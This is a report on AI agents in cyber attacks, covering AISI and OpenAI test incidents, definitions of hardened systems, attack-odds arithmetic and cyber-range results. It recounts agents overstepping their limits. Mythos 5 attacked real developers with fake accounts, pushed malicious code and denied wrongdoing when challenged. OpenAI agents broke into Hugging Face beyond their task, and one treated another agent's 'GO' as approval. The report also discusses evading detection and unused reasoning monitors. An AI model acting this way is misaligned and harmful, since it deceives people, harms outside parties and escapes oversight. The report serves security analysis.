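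### Britain's AI Security Institute and Meta

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It wanted to measure what the agents could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

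Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The count of 19 can make the behaviour seem more widespread than it was, since most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for targets because of coincidental matches in its research. It created several fake accounts, used one to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code, and emailed the developers, pressing them to accept it. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing and replaced it with a new variant.

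Careful human review protected the project when a maintainer refused the code. ABC News describes the episode as a successful hack, but AISI reports that the most serious attempts failed and that no real-world harm has come to light. AISI also says that several attempts nearly succeeded, that stopping them depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

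AISI also accepts that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

A day after AISI's disclosure, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company. ABC News reported that Meta had accidentally given the model internet access. Analysts discussing the summer's incidents, including Meta's, told ABC News that the developers had deliberately removed safeguards to test the models' limits.

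### Failed supervision and undirected attacks

Many people see the test incidents as failures of supervision. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that people had instructed the OpenAI agents to hack and had not built an environment secure enough to contain them. On this view, the agents did roughly what anyone should have expected.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI took the affected internal service offline on 5 July and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The agents were inside Hugging Face by 11 July.

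OpenAI also had safeguards that it was not using. It later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also runs monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

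OpenAI draws a different lesson, that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The company has an interest in saying this about its own product, but METR's findings support it. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined it anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent took part. Not all agents responded this way to the conditions people had set up. A few read the same board, called the attack unethical and left.

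In one exchange on the board, an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems paused, noting that its task did not cover real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. The attack therefore had something like an approval step, but an agent filled the role that the espionage group of 2025 had given to a person.

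Both views can be right. Poor supervision explains why the agents were able to attack an outside company, but not why they attacked Hugging Face in particular, which was their own choice. Suppose Harrow asks an agent to test a copy of its parcel-tracking site and carelessly leaves the internet connection open. The agent gets stuck, works out that the firm that built the site probably has the answer, and breaks into that firm. Harrow is to blame for the open connection, but nobody there chose the software firm as a target, and they may not even know about the break-in.

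### From a goal to a target

The agents got from ExploitGym to Hugging Face in steps that each made some sense. To pass the test, they needed to know how the grader worked. Records of earlier runs might show that, and Hugging Face might have such records. Someone at OpenAI reading the task beforehand would have found no mention of Hugging Face. An agent tends to choose targets further removed from its goal when the task is impossible, because it runs out of permitted things to try while it still has time and computing power.

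In the agent session in Zhuhai in May 2026, the operator also let an agent choose its victim, but had set it to look for systems to break into. OpenAI, by contrast, instructed each agent to work on only one flaw in one practice program, and the agents violated that restriction.

In the four deliberate campaigns, a person wanted an attack to happen and gave an agent the means. That was not true of Hugging Face, because OpenAI wanted attacks on practice software only. The claim that people direct these tools must therefore be weakened to say only that somebody started the agents and could have stopped them. That still matters for prevention, since OpenAI had several chances to intervene.

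It does much less for the company that gets attacked. Harrow can guess that a thief might want its customer database and spend its security budget accordingly, but it can't foresee that somebody else's agent will decide a file on its network would help with an unrelated task. Hugging Face became a target because of data its users had stored there.

Most of these agents had already been told to hack something, so it is unclear how often agents would do the same in ordinary work. Anthropic considers it unlikely, because ordinary users do not ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its public products have safeguards that the tests lacked. A minor case in OpenAI's technical report is some evidence to the contrary. On 13 May, an agent with internet access was doing a training task that did not involve hacking, and it needed a protein database file that it could not find. It searched Hugging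 Face and tried to get the file with a user's credential that was already publicly exposed. This was far less serious than the July intrusion, and a single case cannot show how common such behaviour is.

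## What makes a system hardened

Agents gained administrator-level access inside Hugging Face, a company with its own security staff. This counts against the claim that hardened systems are safe only if Hugging Face's systems were hardened, and people in the field use "hardened" in several ways.

One definition from NIST, the American standards body, covers only "a process intended to eliminate a means of attack" by patching flaws and turning off unneeded services. OpenSSF's *Hardening* (2025), a glossary entry from an open-source software security foundation, quotes this definition but also counts measures that only reduce risk. In MITRE's *Harden*, part of a catalogue of defensive methods, the purpose of hardening is to make attacks require more resources. A company can therefore harden a system in MITRE's sense without eliminating any means of attack.

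MITRE puts the detection of intruders in a separate category, because hardening mostly happens before a system goes into use. But a definition used to judge AI agents needs to include detection, since an agent that nobody notices can keep trying. A caveat in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* supports including detection. The institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts.

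### Six properties that come in degrees

A hardened system in this sense has six properties, and an owner can do more or less about each of them.

| Property | A modest version | A stronger version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known flaws patched | Critical updates within two weeks | Updates to internet-facing software within a day of an exploit appearing |
| Few exposed services | A firewall that blocks most ports | A current list of every machine facing the internet, with everything unneeded switched off |
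| Least privilege | Separate accounts for administrators | Each person and program can do only what the job requires |
| Strong login | A password and a code sent by text message | A physical key that does not work on a fake login page |
| Segmentation | Payroll on its own network | Each service accepts connections only from the few others that need it |
| Monitoring and response | Somebody reads the alerts on weekdays | Staff can shut an intruder out at any hour |

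These properties also weaken over time. A system that was fully patched in January may have a dozen known flaws by March. NIST's glossary entry for *proactive cyber defense* describes hardening as part of a continuous process.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), last updated in November 2023, grades organisations from zero to three according to the kind of attacker they can withstand. Level One is meant to protect against attackers who use widely available methods and will take any victim. Level Three is meant to protect against attackers who focus on particular targets and put some effort into getting round the targets' defences. The directorate warns that even Level Three will not stop an attacker who is willing and able to spend enough time and money.

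AI agents fit this scale badly because it describes attackers who will target anyone as slow and crude. The directorate lists quick use of newly public exploits as a mark of a Level Three attacker, but exploit_agent worked just as quickly against common web software. A company that chose Level One because it expected only opportunists may now face much faster ones. It would still have some protection, because Level One requires it to patch internet-facing services within 48 hours when a flaw is critical or a working exploit exists.

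A high average across the six properties can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one way in. Even if Harrow Freight patched everything else within a day, an attacker could still get in through its forgotten trade-fair machine. Level One also requires an automatic search for machines on the network at least once a fortnight, which would probably have found the trade-fair machine soon after the fair.

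### Skilled staff, certificates and a clean record

A system run by professionals isn't necessarily hardened, though people often assume it is. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the AI Security Institute, which has skilled engineers, tested its own research platform over two weeks. Staff gave several models an ordinary researcher's access to a copy of the platform that held no real data. One model found a chain of five steps that let a user reach other users' work, for under £150. The engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

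The copy had the same alerting systems as the real platform. A basic commercial one flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected their repeated attempts to take on other credentials. The platform was professionally run, but it was weak on least privilege and only partly able to detect an intruder. The agents started inside, so the exercise did not test whether an outsider could have got in. The institute fixed what the models found, which left the platform better hardened.

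A certificate is better evidence that a system is hardened than the quality of its staff, because somebody has checked the system against a list. Britain's best-known list, in the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), covers firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and protection against malware. Since April 2026, according to TechRadar's *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials’ new rules*, a company fails automatically if it takes more than 14 days to install a high-risk or critical update. It must also protect its cloud services with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

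A company can meet these requirements and still be easy to attack. It may certify just one separately managed part of its network if it can justify leaving out the rest. The scheme does not cover custom-written parts of web applications, so Harrow could pass with a serious flaw in a custom-built parcel-tracking site. None of the five controls requires anyone to watch for intruders, and Industrial News' *Cyber Essentials raises bar on cyber basics* cautions that a certificate does not mean a company is ready to respond to an incident. A company that installs every critical update on the thirteenth day after its release would also pass, though a system like exploit_agent might have had a working exploit for most of that time. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends patching internet-facing software within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

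The weakest evidence that a system is hardened is that nobody has broken in so far. Borah (2026), in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, argues that the scarcity of human expertise protected many systems whose owners thought they were secure. Borah works for a company that sells AI security products and so has an interest in alarming people, but simple economics supports the argument. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarises a 2025 toy model by Nicholas Carlini and others, in which an exploit is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit.

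Suppose 50 freight companies use the same little-known booking program, and a thief could make $400 from each, or $20,000 in total. If a specialist would need $40,000 worth of time to find a flaw and write an exploit, an attack would lose money, so thieves leave the program alone and it keeps a clean record. If an agent can do the same work for $2,000, the thief makes $18,000. The program is as secure as it was before, but its clean record showed only that attacks had been too expensive to be profitable.

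### An exposed key and a disconnected machine

A software company might patch within hours and have staff on watch all night, but one of its engineers might accidentally publish a key, a credential that programs use, in public code. Whether the company's systems are still hardened depends on what a stranger could do with the key. If it expires within an hour and works only from a company laptop, they could do very little. But a permanent key with administrator rights means the system behind it is not hardened, however good the rest of the company's security is. Anthropic advises designing systems so that stolen credentials alone are never enough to get in.

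Hugging Face was somewhere between these two versions. The credentials that agents found in public did not get them far without zero-days, as one would hope with a hardened system, but the company fell short on least privilege inside its network. Because its systems were partly hardened, the intrusion is only partial evidence against the reassuring argument.

A twenty-year-old computer that runs a machine tool may have hundreds of known flaws and no password, and so fail most of the six tests. But if it has no connection to any network, an agent on the internet can do nothing to it, however hard the agent tries. The NCSC's requirements would not apply, because they cover only devices that connect to the internet or control traffic to it. The security consultancy TrustedSec stresses this kind of protection in *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, arguing that people who worry about a flaw often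 forget to ask whether an attacker can reach it.

The old computer is better described as isolated than hardened, because its only defence, though a very strong one, is that it isn't connected to a network. If a technician connects it to the office network for an afternoon to copy files, any intruder already on that network can take it over. A hardened machine would have a good chance of resisting the intruder.

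### Hard barriers and friction

The disconnected computer has a hard barrier, a defence that stops an attacker, however patient, unless somebody finds a new flaw in it. Other defences only add friction, making an attack slow, tedious or costly. Moving Harrow's staff login page to an unusual port would add friction, because an intruder would need a longer scan to find it. Harrow could create a hard barrier by removing the connection between the dispatch office and payroll, since no amount of scanning from the dispatch office would then reach payroll.

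Much of the recent discussion of this difference goes back to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 7 April. It describes tests on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many of the internet's servers use. Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but even after several thousand scans it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack, because the kernel has several layers of defence. When it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, it gained complete control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws.

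From this, Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences relying mainly on "friction rather than hard barriers may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries". This was a forecast about defences built into software, and their examples of hard barriers are technical. One is KASLR, which places the kernel's contents at random positions in memory so that an attacker does not know where to strike. Yet the same post describes Mythos Preview using another flaw to find those positions and get past KASLR. An attacker can therefore get past a hard barrier in their sense, but needs an additional flaw to do so, because persistence alone is not enough.

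They state that all the exploits they discuss worked on fully "hardened" systems, by which they mean that the software's own defences were switched on. A footnote makes an exception for a set of Firefox tests, which ran without the browser's sandbox, a layer that confines a successful attack. No security staff were watching any of these systems, so the results do not show how Mythos Preview would perform against a system with all six properties.

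Three days later, Anthropic applied the distinction to company networks and dropped the "may", calling several kinds of friction "much less effective" against an adversary that can grind through tedious steps. Its examples were extra machines to pass through, limits on how often someone can try, unusual port numbers, and login codes sent by text message. It preferred credentials tied to a physical device, tokens that expire, and the absence of a network path. Anthropic said it had ranked its advice by which controls it had seen hold up or degrade, but it gave no measurements.

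The reasoning is plausible even without measurements, because friction works by using up a person's time and patience. Suppose an intruder at Harrow suspects that one of 10,000 files on a shared drive contains a password. At a minute per file, a person would need about 167 hours, or a month of working days, and would probably give up. At five seconds per file, an agent would need about 14 hours, and twenty copies working in parallel would need about 42 minutes. If the machine the intruder controls has no connection to the drive, neither the person nor the agents can search it.

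TrustedSec disagrees with Anthropic about one item on the list, arguing that limits on attempts still work at machine speed. Both can be right, depending on how the limit works. If a login page accepts five guesses an hour at a four-digit code, an agent can try all 10,000 codes in about 83 days, and it can easily wait that long. If the page instead locks the account after ten wrong guesses until a member of staff has checked with its owner, the agent has a one in a thousand chance of getting in before the lock. This lock is much closer to a hard barrier than the hourly limit is. TrustedSec also argues that such barriers are real but that hardly anyone enforces them everywhere. Most companies have built up years of exceptions and half-finished installations, and agents can search for these gaps with little effort.

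A more pessimistic view treats all security as friction. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays an argument for this view by Drew Breunig. He noticed that Mythos Preview got further in the AI Security Institute's tests the more computing power it was allowed to use. If this continues without limit, Breunig reasons, defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. This may fairly describe large programs with many undiscovered flaws. It is less convincing for a whole network, because the owner can also remove a service or connection at little cost, and an attacker cannot restore it by spending more.

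### Steps, retries and detection

Simple arithmetic shows how differently friction, barriers and detection affect an agent that keeps trying. Suppose a break-in at Harrow takes six steps: finding a machine, getting in, gaining wider permissions, moving to another machine, finding the customer database and copying it out. Friction makes each step fail one time in five, and the agent starts over after any failure.

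If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing each of six steps, its chance of completing all six in one try is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Over ten independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, or about 95 per cent. Friction that stops about three in four single tries therefore gives little protection against an agent that can try ten times.

Now suppose Harrow replaces one of the six steps with a hard barrier that the agent passes once in a thousand tries, to represent the small chance of finding a new flaw in it. A single try succeeds with probability 0.8⁵ × 0.001, or about 0.03 per cent, and ten tries give about 0.3 per cent. If nobody reacts, however, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once after roughly 9,100 tries.

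Detection does limit how much an agent can gain by retrying. Suppose there is no hard barrier, but at each step the agent has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and shut out for good. If it escapes notice, the step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, as before. The chance of getting through one step is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance of getting through all six in one try is 0.64⁶, or about 7 per cent. The agent is caught in about 52 per cent of tries, and in the remaining 41 per cent it fails unnoticed and starts again. With unlimited tries, its chance of success is 7 / (7 + 52), or about 12 per cent.

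| Harrow's defences | One try | Ten tries | Unlimited tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friction at all six steps | 26% | 95% | Nearly certain |
| Friction at five steps, a hard barrier at one | 0.03% | 0.3% | Nearly certain, but slow |
| Friction and a 20% chance of being caught at every step | 7% | 12% | 12% |

A more skilful agent would gain little in the last case. Even if it never failed a step, it would have to avoid being caught at all six, which happens only 26 per cent of the time. Hiding better would help it far more. If the chance of being caught at each step fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, an agent that still failed one step in five would eventually succeed about 77 per cent of the time.

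All these figures depend on assumptions that don't hold in real attacks. An agent usually doesn't have to start again after a failure. If it can repeat just the step that failed, up to three tries at each step give it a 95 per cent chance of success when nobody is watching. With detection at 20 per cent, unlimited tries raise its chance from 12 per cent to about 20 per cent. Being shut out may not be final either. An attacker who could run five independent campaigns, each with a 12 per cent chance, would succeed at least once about 46 per cent of the time.

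Assuming that tries are independent can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the 26 per cent means that about a quarter of companies have a weakness that always works and the rest do not have it. Ten tries at one company then have the same 26 per cent chance of success as a single try. In the agent session in Zhuhai in May 2026, repeating the n8n exploit would not have helped, because the forms would still have required a login. Anthropic also notes, in a post about exploit-writing tests, that attackers may get only one attempt with an exploit, which is why they value reliable ones.

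The figure for the hard barrier is the least dependable, because a single zero-day can change it overnight. If an agent finds a flaw that gets it through the barrier 80 per cent of the time, Harrow's figures return to 26 per cent for one try and 95 per cent for ten. TrustedSec describes a recent example in WordPress, a widely used program for building websites. Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, used agents to find flaws that let anyone on the internet take over a standard installation. The flaws removed the barrier at every such site at once, so the sites' chances can't be treated as independent.

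A second barrier at another step limits what an attacker can do with a zero-day. If two of Harrow's six steps were hard barriers and a zero-day opened one of them, a single attempt would still succeed only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Hugging Face could have had a second barrier where it had an account with too many rights.

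## How agents fare against test networks, with and without defenders

The odds for Harrow Freight came from made-up success rates, but researchers can measure real ones on cyber ranges. Much of the public evidence comes from AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. Its published tests range from GPT-4o, an August 2024 model, to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026. The models improved so quickly in those two years that AISI had to keep building harder networks.

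### What a cyber range measures

In simpler hacking tests, a model has to find one weakness and bring back a flag. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level tests of this kind, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. But a break-in like the one at Harrow requires many such steps in sequence.

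A range tests the whole sequence. Experts working for AISI set up a network of machines and services whose flaws form a chain of steps. The agent gets a goal and a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Testers count how many steps the agent completes before the budget runs out, so one that steals a password and gets stuck scores higher than one that never gets past its first scan.

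AISI's first two ranges leave out most of what makes a network hardened. The attack chain begins after the agent has gained access to the network, so it doesn't have to get past anything like Harrow's firewall or login page. Nobody monitors the machines, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure there was a way through. This is sensible for comparing models, because any failure is then the agent's, but it makes the ranges poor evidence about real companies, where there may be no way through.

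### The corporate and industrial ranges

In AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, an agent needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The industrial range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on a control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in a factory or power plant.

AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the corporate range, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

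In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole corporate network, in three of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a newer version did so in six of ten runs and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. By the summer, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were getting nearly all the way through the corporate network.

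| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that took over the corporate network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.7 with 10 million tokens | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 with 10 million tokens, 16 with 100 million | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 with 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
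| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly all | Not stated |

Ten runs are too few to measure small differences reliably. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would do this much better by luck about 18 per cent of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version improved, since the first version never finished it. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure is little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

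Counting steps can also make an agent look closer to success than it was. The best run by any of the seven earlier models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. An expert would have needed about six hours for those steps and about 14 for the whole range, so the agent had done less than half the work. AISI later put the expert's total at 20 hours, which suggests such estimates are rough.

Agents get a good deal further when they can use more tokens. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of steps to the average. For Opus 4.6, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens added about six. If that trend held, Opus 4.6 would complete about 22 steps with a billion tokens, the same as Mythos Preview completed with 100 million. An operator needs no technical skill to buy more tokens. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, The Decoder reports,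 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software built around the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap piece of extra software then closed the gap. A range score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold and budget, and a determined attacker may do better than the tester did.

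If each run has a 30 per cent chance of success, five independent runs have an 83 per cent chance of at least one takeover, provided nobody interrupts them. AISI drew the narrow conclusion from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. Harrow is such a company, and its owners should worry. A firm with a divided network and people watching it can learn much less from these runs.

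### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

AISI also estimates how fast hacking ability is growing, using a separate set of shorter tasks. It measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need, which it determined by timing people on more than a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

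In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. A horizon of 16 minutes would take more than three years to reach eight hours at the slower rate, and just under two years at the faster one.

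Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them, even with the limit on tokens. AISI could not say whether the two models were the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy to measure them properly.

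The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust for the period it covers. Leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a similar figure of 4.2 months from METR's separate measurements of software tasks. But the tasks are self-contained puzzles with known solutions, and AISI accepts that the trend can't be used to predict how agents will fare against defended systems.

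### A live university network

An earlier experiment avoided planted flaws by using a real network. In December 2025 a Stanford-led team published *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, in which ten professional testers and several agents searched a university's live network of about 8,000 machines for vulnerabilities. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine vulnerabilities and came second overall, behind one of the professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

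About 18 per cent of ARTEMIS's reports were wrong, and it struggled with graphical programs. Agents with simpler scaffolds did worse than most of the professionals.

The study shows that a year ago, agents running older models could find real flaws that nobody had planted. It is weaker evidence about hardened systems. A university network is large and open, and tends to collect forgotten machines like Harrow's. The score was for finding vulnerabilities, not for taking over the network. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through activity they would otherwise have stopped.

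### Zero Energy

AISI's newest large test uses a network that AISI controls and has no planted route. AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents targeted outsiders in the summer of 2026, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of its testing could resume. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the hardest range AISI had built so far.

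Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows machines, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated machine for sensitive tasks, the machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and software on them blocks suspicious activity.

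The agent started with no credentials and no internet access. AISI told it only its goal, which was to recover a stored form of the password of the chief administrator account in the research group. According to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to find out whether models could discover a route through a carefully reviewed network that had no intentional one.

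GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, and a technical fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

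News reports often led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying he had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

How the agents got in matters at least as much as how often they did. The agent in Zhuhai downloaded public exploits and moved on when those failed. AISI reports that on Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Fixing every published flaw gives less protection against an agent that can do original research than against one that looks for familiar mistakes.

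GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is some evidence that hardening helps. The same model nearly completes The Last Ones, so the stronger controls, and perhaps the lack of a planted route, made a difference. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. In further tests, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither of those two models completed its hardest range. Good configuration stopped some leading models of the summer but not OpenAI's best models of the autumn, so it delayed the agents by a few months.

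### How hardened Zero Energy was

Zero Energy comes closer to a hardened system than the earlier ranges, but it falls short on several of the six properties.

| Property | Zero Energy |
| --- | --- |
| Known flaws patched | No updates from September 2026 or later |
| Few exposed services | Experts reviewed the design, but a router mistake exposed internal services |
| Least privilege | A dedicated machine for administrators' work |
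| Strong login | Single sign-on, but with a Windows protection for credentials turned off |
| Segmentation | Separate corporate, management and research groups, weakened by the router mistake |
| Monitoring and response | Automatic protection on machines, but nobody to respond |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the network was at least ten weeks behind on updates. If any missing update was critical, a company in that state would have missed the 14-day limit for installing it under Cyber Essentials. AISI also turned off the Windows protection because it did not work well with the way the range simulates machines. A careful owner would have installed the updates and left the protection on, which would have put more obstacles in the agent's way but might not have stopped it.

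The router mistake matters more because it let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI therefore treats the agents as having started with a foothold inside the network, but without a credential. At Harrow, the equivalent would be an attacker who is already past the firewall. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

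The result is probably still relevant to real networks despite that mistake. AISI spent five months on the network, with professional help and an expert review, and still left a route open by accident. Hugging Face made a similar mistake with its over-privileged account. If people this careful make such mistakes, an ordinary company's network probably contains some too, even if it was designed to be secure.

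In other ways the test was harder than a real attack, or at least different. Without the internet, the agents could not look up newly published exploits. They also had no dispatcher to trick with a fake login page and no old machine left over from a trade fair to exploit. Zero Energy has no real users or cloud services and is smaller than most company networks, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search through.

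The perfect score is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy. If its true success rate there were below about 78 per cent, it would have less than a one in twenty chance of winning 12 times in a row. But because all 12 runs attacked the same network, they provide little evidence about others. Even if only one in ten networks built to this standard had a way through, AISI would have had a one in ten chance of building such a network, and a capable agent would then have found the way through repeatedly. To learn how many well-built networks would fall, researchers need to test many networks rather than run more attempts on one.

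Two outside assessments of GPT-6 Astra seem to contradict each other about attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can, for example, carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. AISI believes Zero Energy supports this rating for both Astra models. But Irregular, a company that tests AI models, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

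The findings probably differ because the two evaluators set different standards for "hardened". Irregular used the word "fully", which could exclude a network like Zero Energy that was well designed but out of date and unattended. Irregular still judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Together, the two assessments are strong evidence against relying on good design alone once an intruder is inside. They do not establish whether an agent can defeat a network with all six properties.

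The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the results before that question was settled. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the models' progress as changing the risk calculation for every organisation. That view is reasonable even if Zero Energy was an easier target than AISI intended, because few organisations are better protected than Zero Energy was.

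AISI switched off the models' usual safeguards for all of these tests, as it had in July. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards before launch. With them on, a member of the public who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company should get a different result. But the model's developer controls these safeguards, and a target can't count on an attacker's model having any.

### What changes when somebody defends the network

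In April 2026 AISI promised ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intruders on each machine, and a response during the attack. Zero Energy only partly fulfils this promise, since it had automatic protection but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut intruders out. The 23 successful runs therefore provide no evidence about whether the agents could have stayed hidden.

Irregular's tests provide some evidence on how well agents hide, and it is less alarming than the rest. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 per cent respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection it scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the older model. On these figures, agents have improved most at the skills that, according to the Harrow calculation, would help them least against a watched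 network.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) tested attacking agents on networks with and without AI defenders. The attackers' success rates ranged from 41 to 100 per cent without defenders and from 0 to 55 per cent with them. This is the clearest experimental support so far for including response in the definition of a hardened system, because the defenders lowered success rates by reacting to attacks.

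The upper end of the second range should still worry defenders, because an agent that succeeds 55 per cent of the time against an active defender has an 80 per cent chance of getting through at least once in two independent campaigns. The experiment predates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and nobody has published a similar test with them. Attackers and defenders may both have improved since then, so current success rates could be higher or lower.

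An AI defender is also harder to use in a working company than on a simulated network. On a network without ordinary staff, almost any unusual activity is part of the attack. At Harrow, a dispatcher who logs in at midnight might be an intruder or might be dealing with a late lorry, and a defender that locked out everyone who did this would soon stop freight from moving. SecurityBrief US reports on a benchmark from the security company Simbian that tested how well models detect attacks in data from real systems. Current models fell well short of being able to defend a network by themselves. Simbian sells AI security products and designed the test itself, but the result is consistent with the difficulty of telling intruders from staff.

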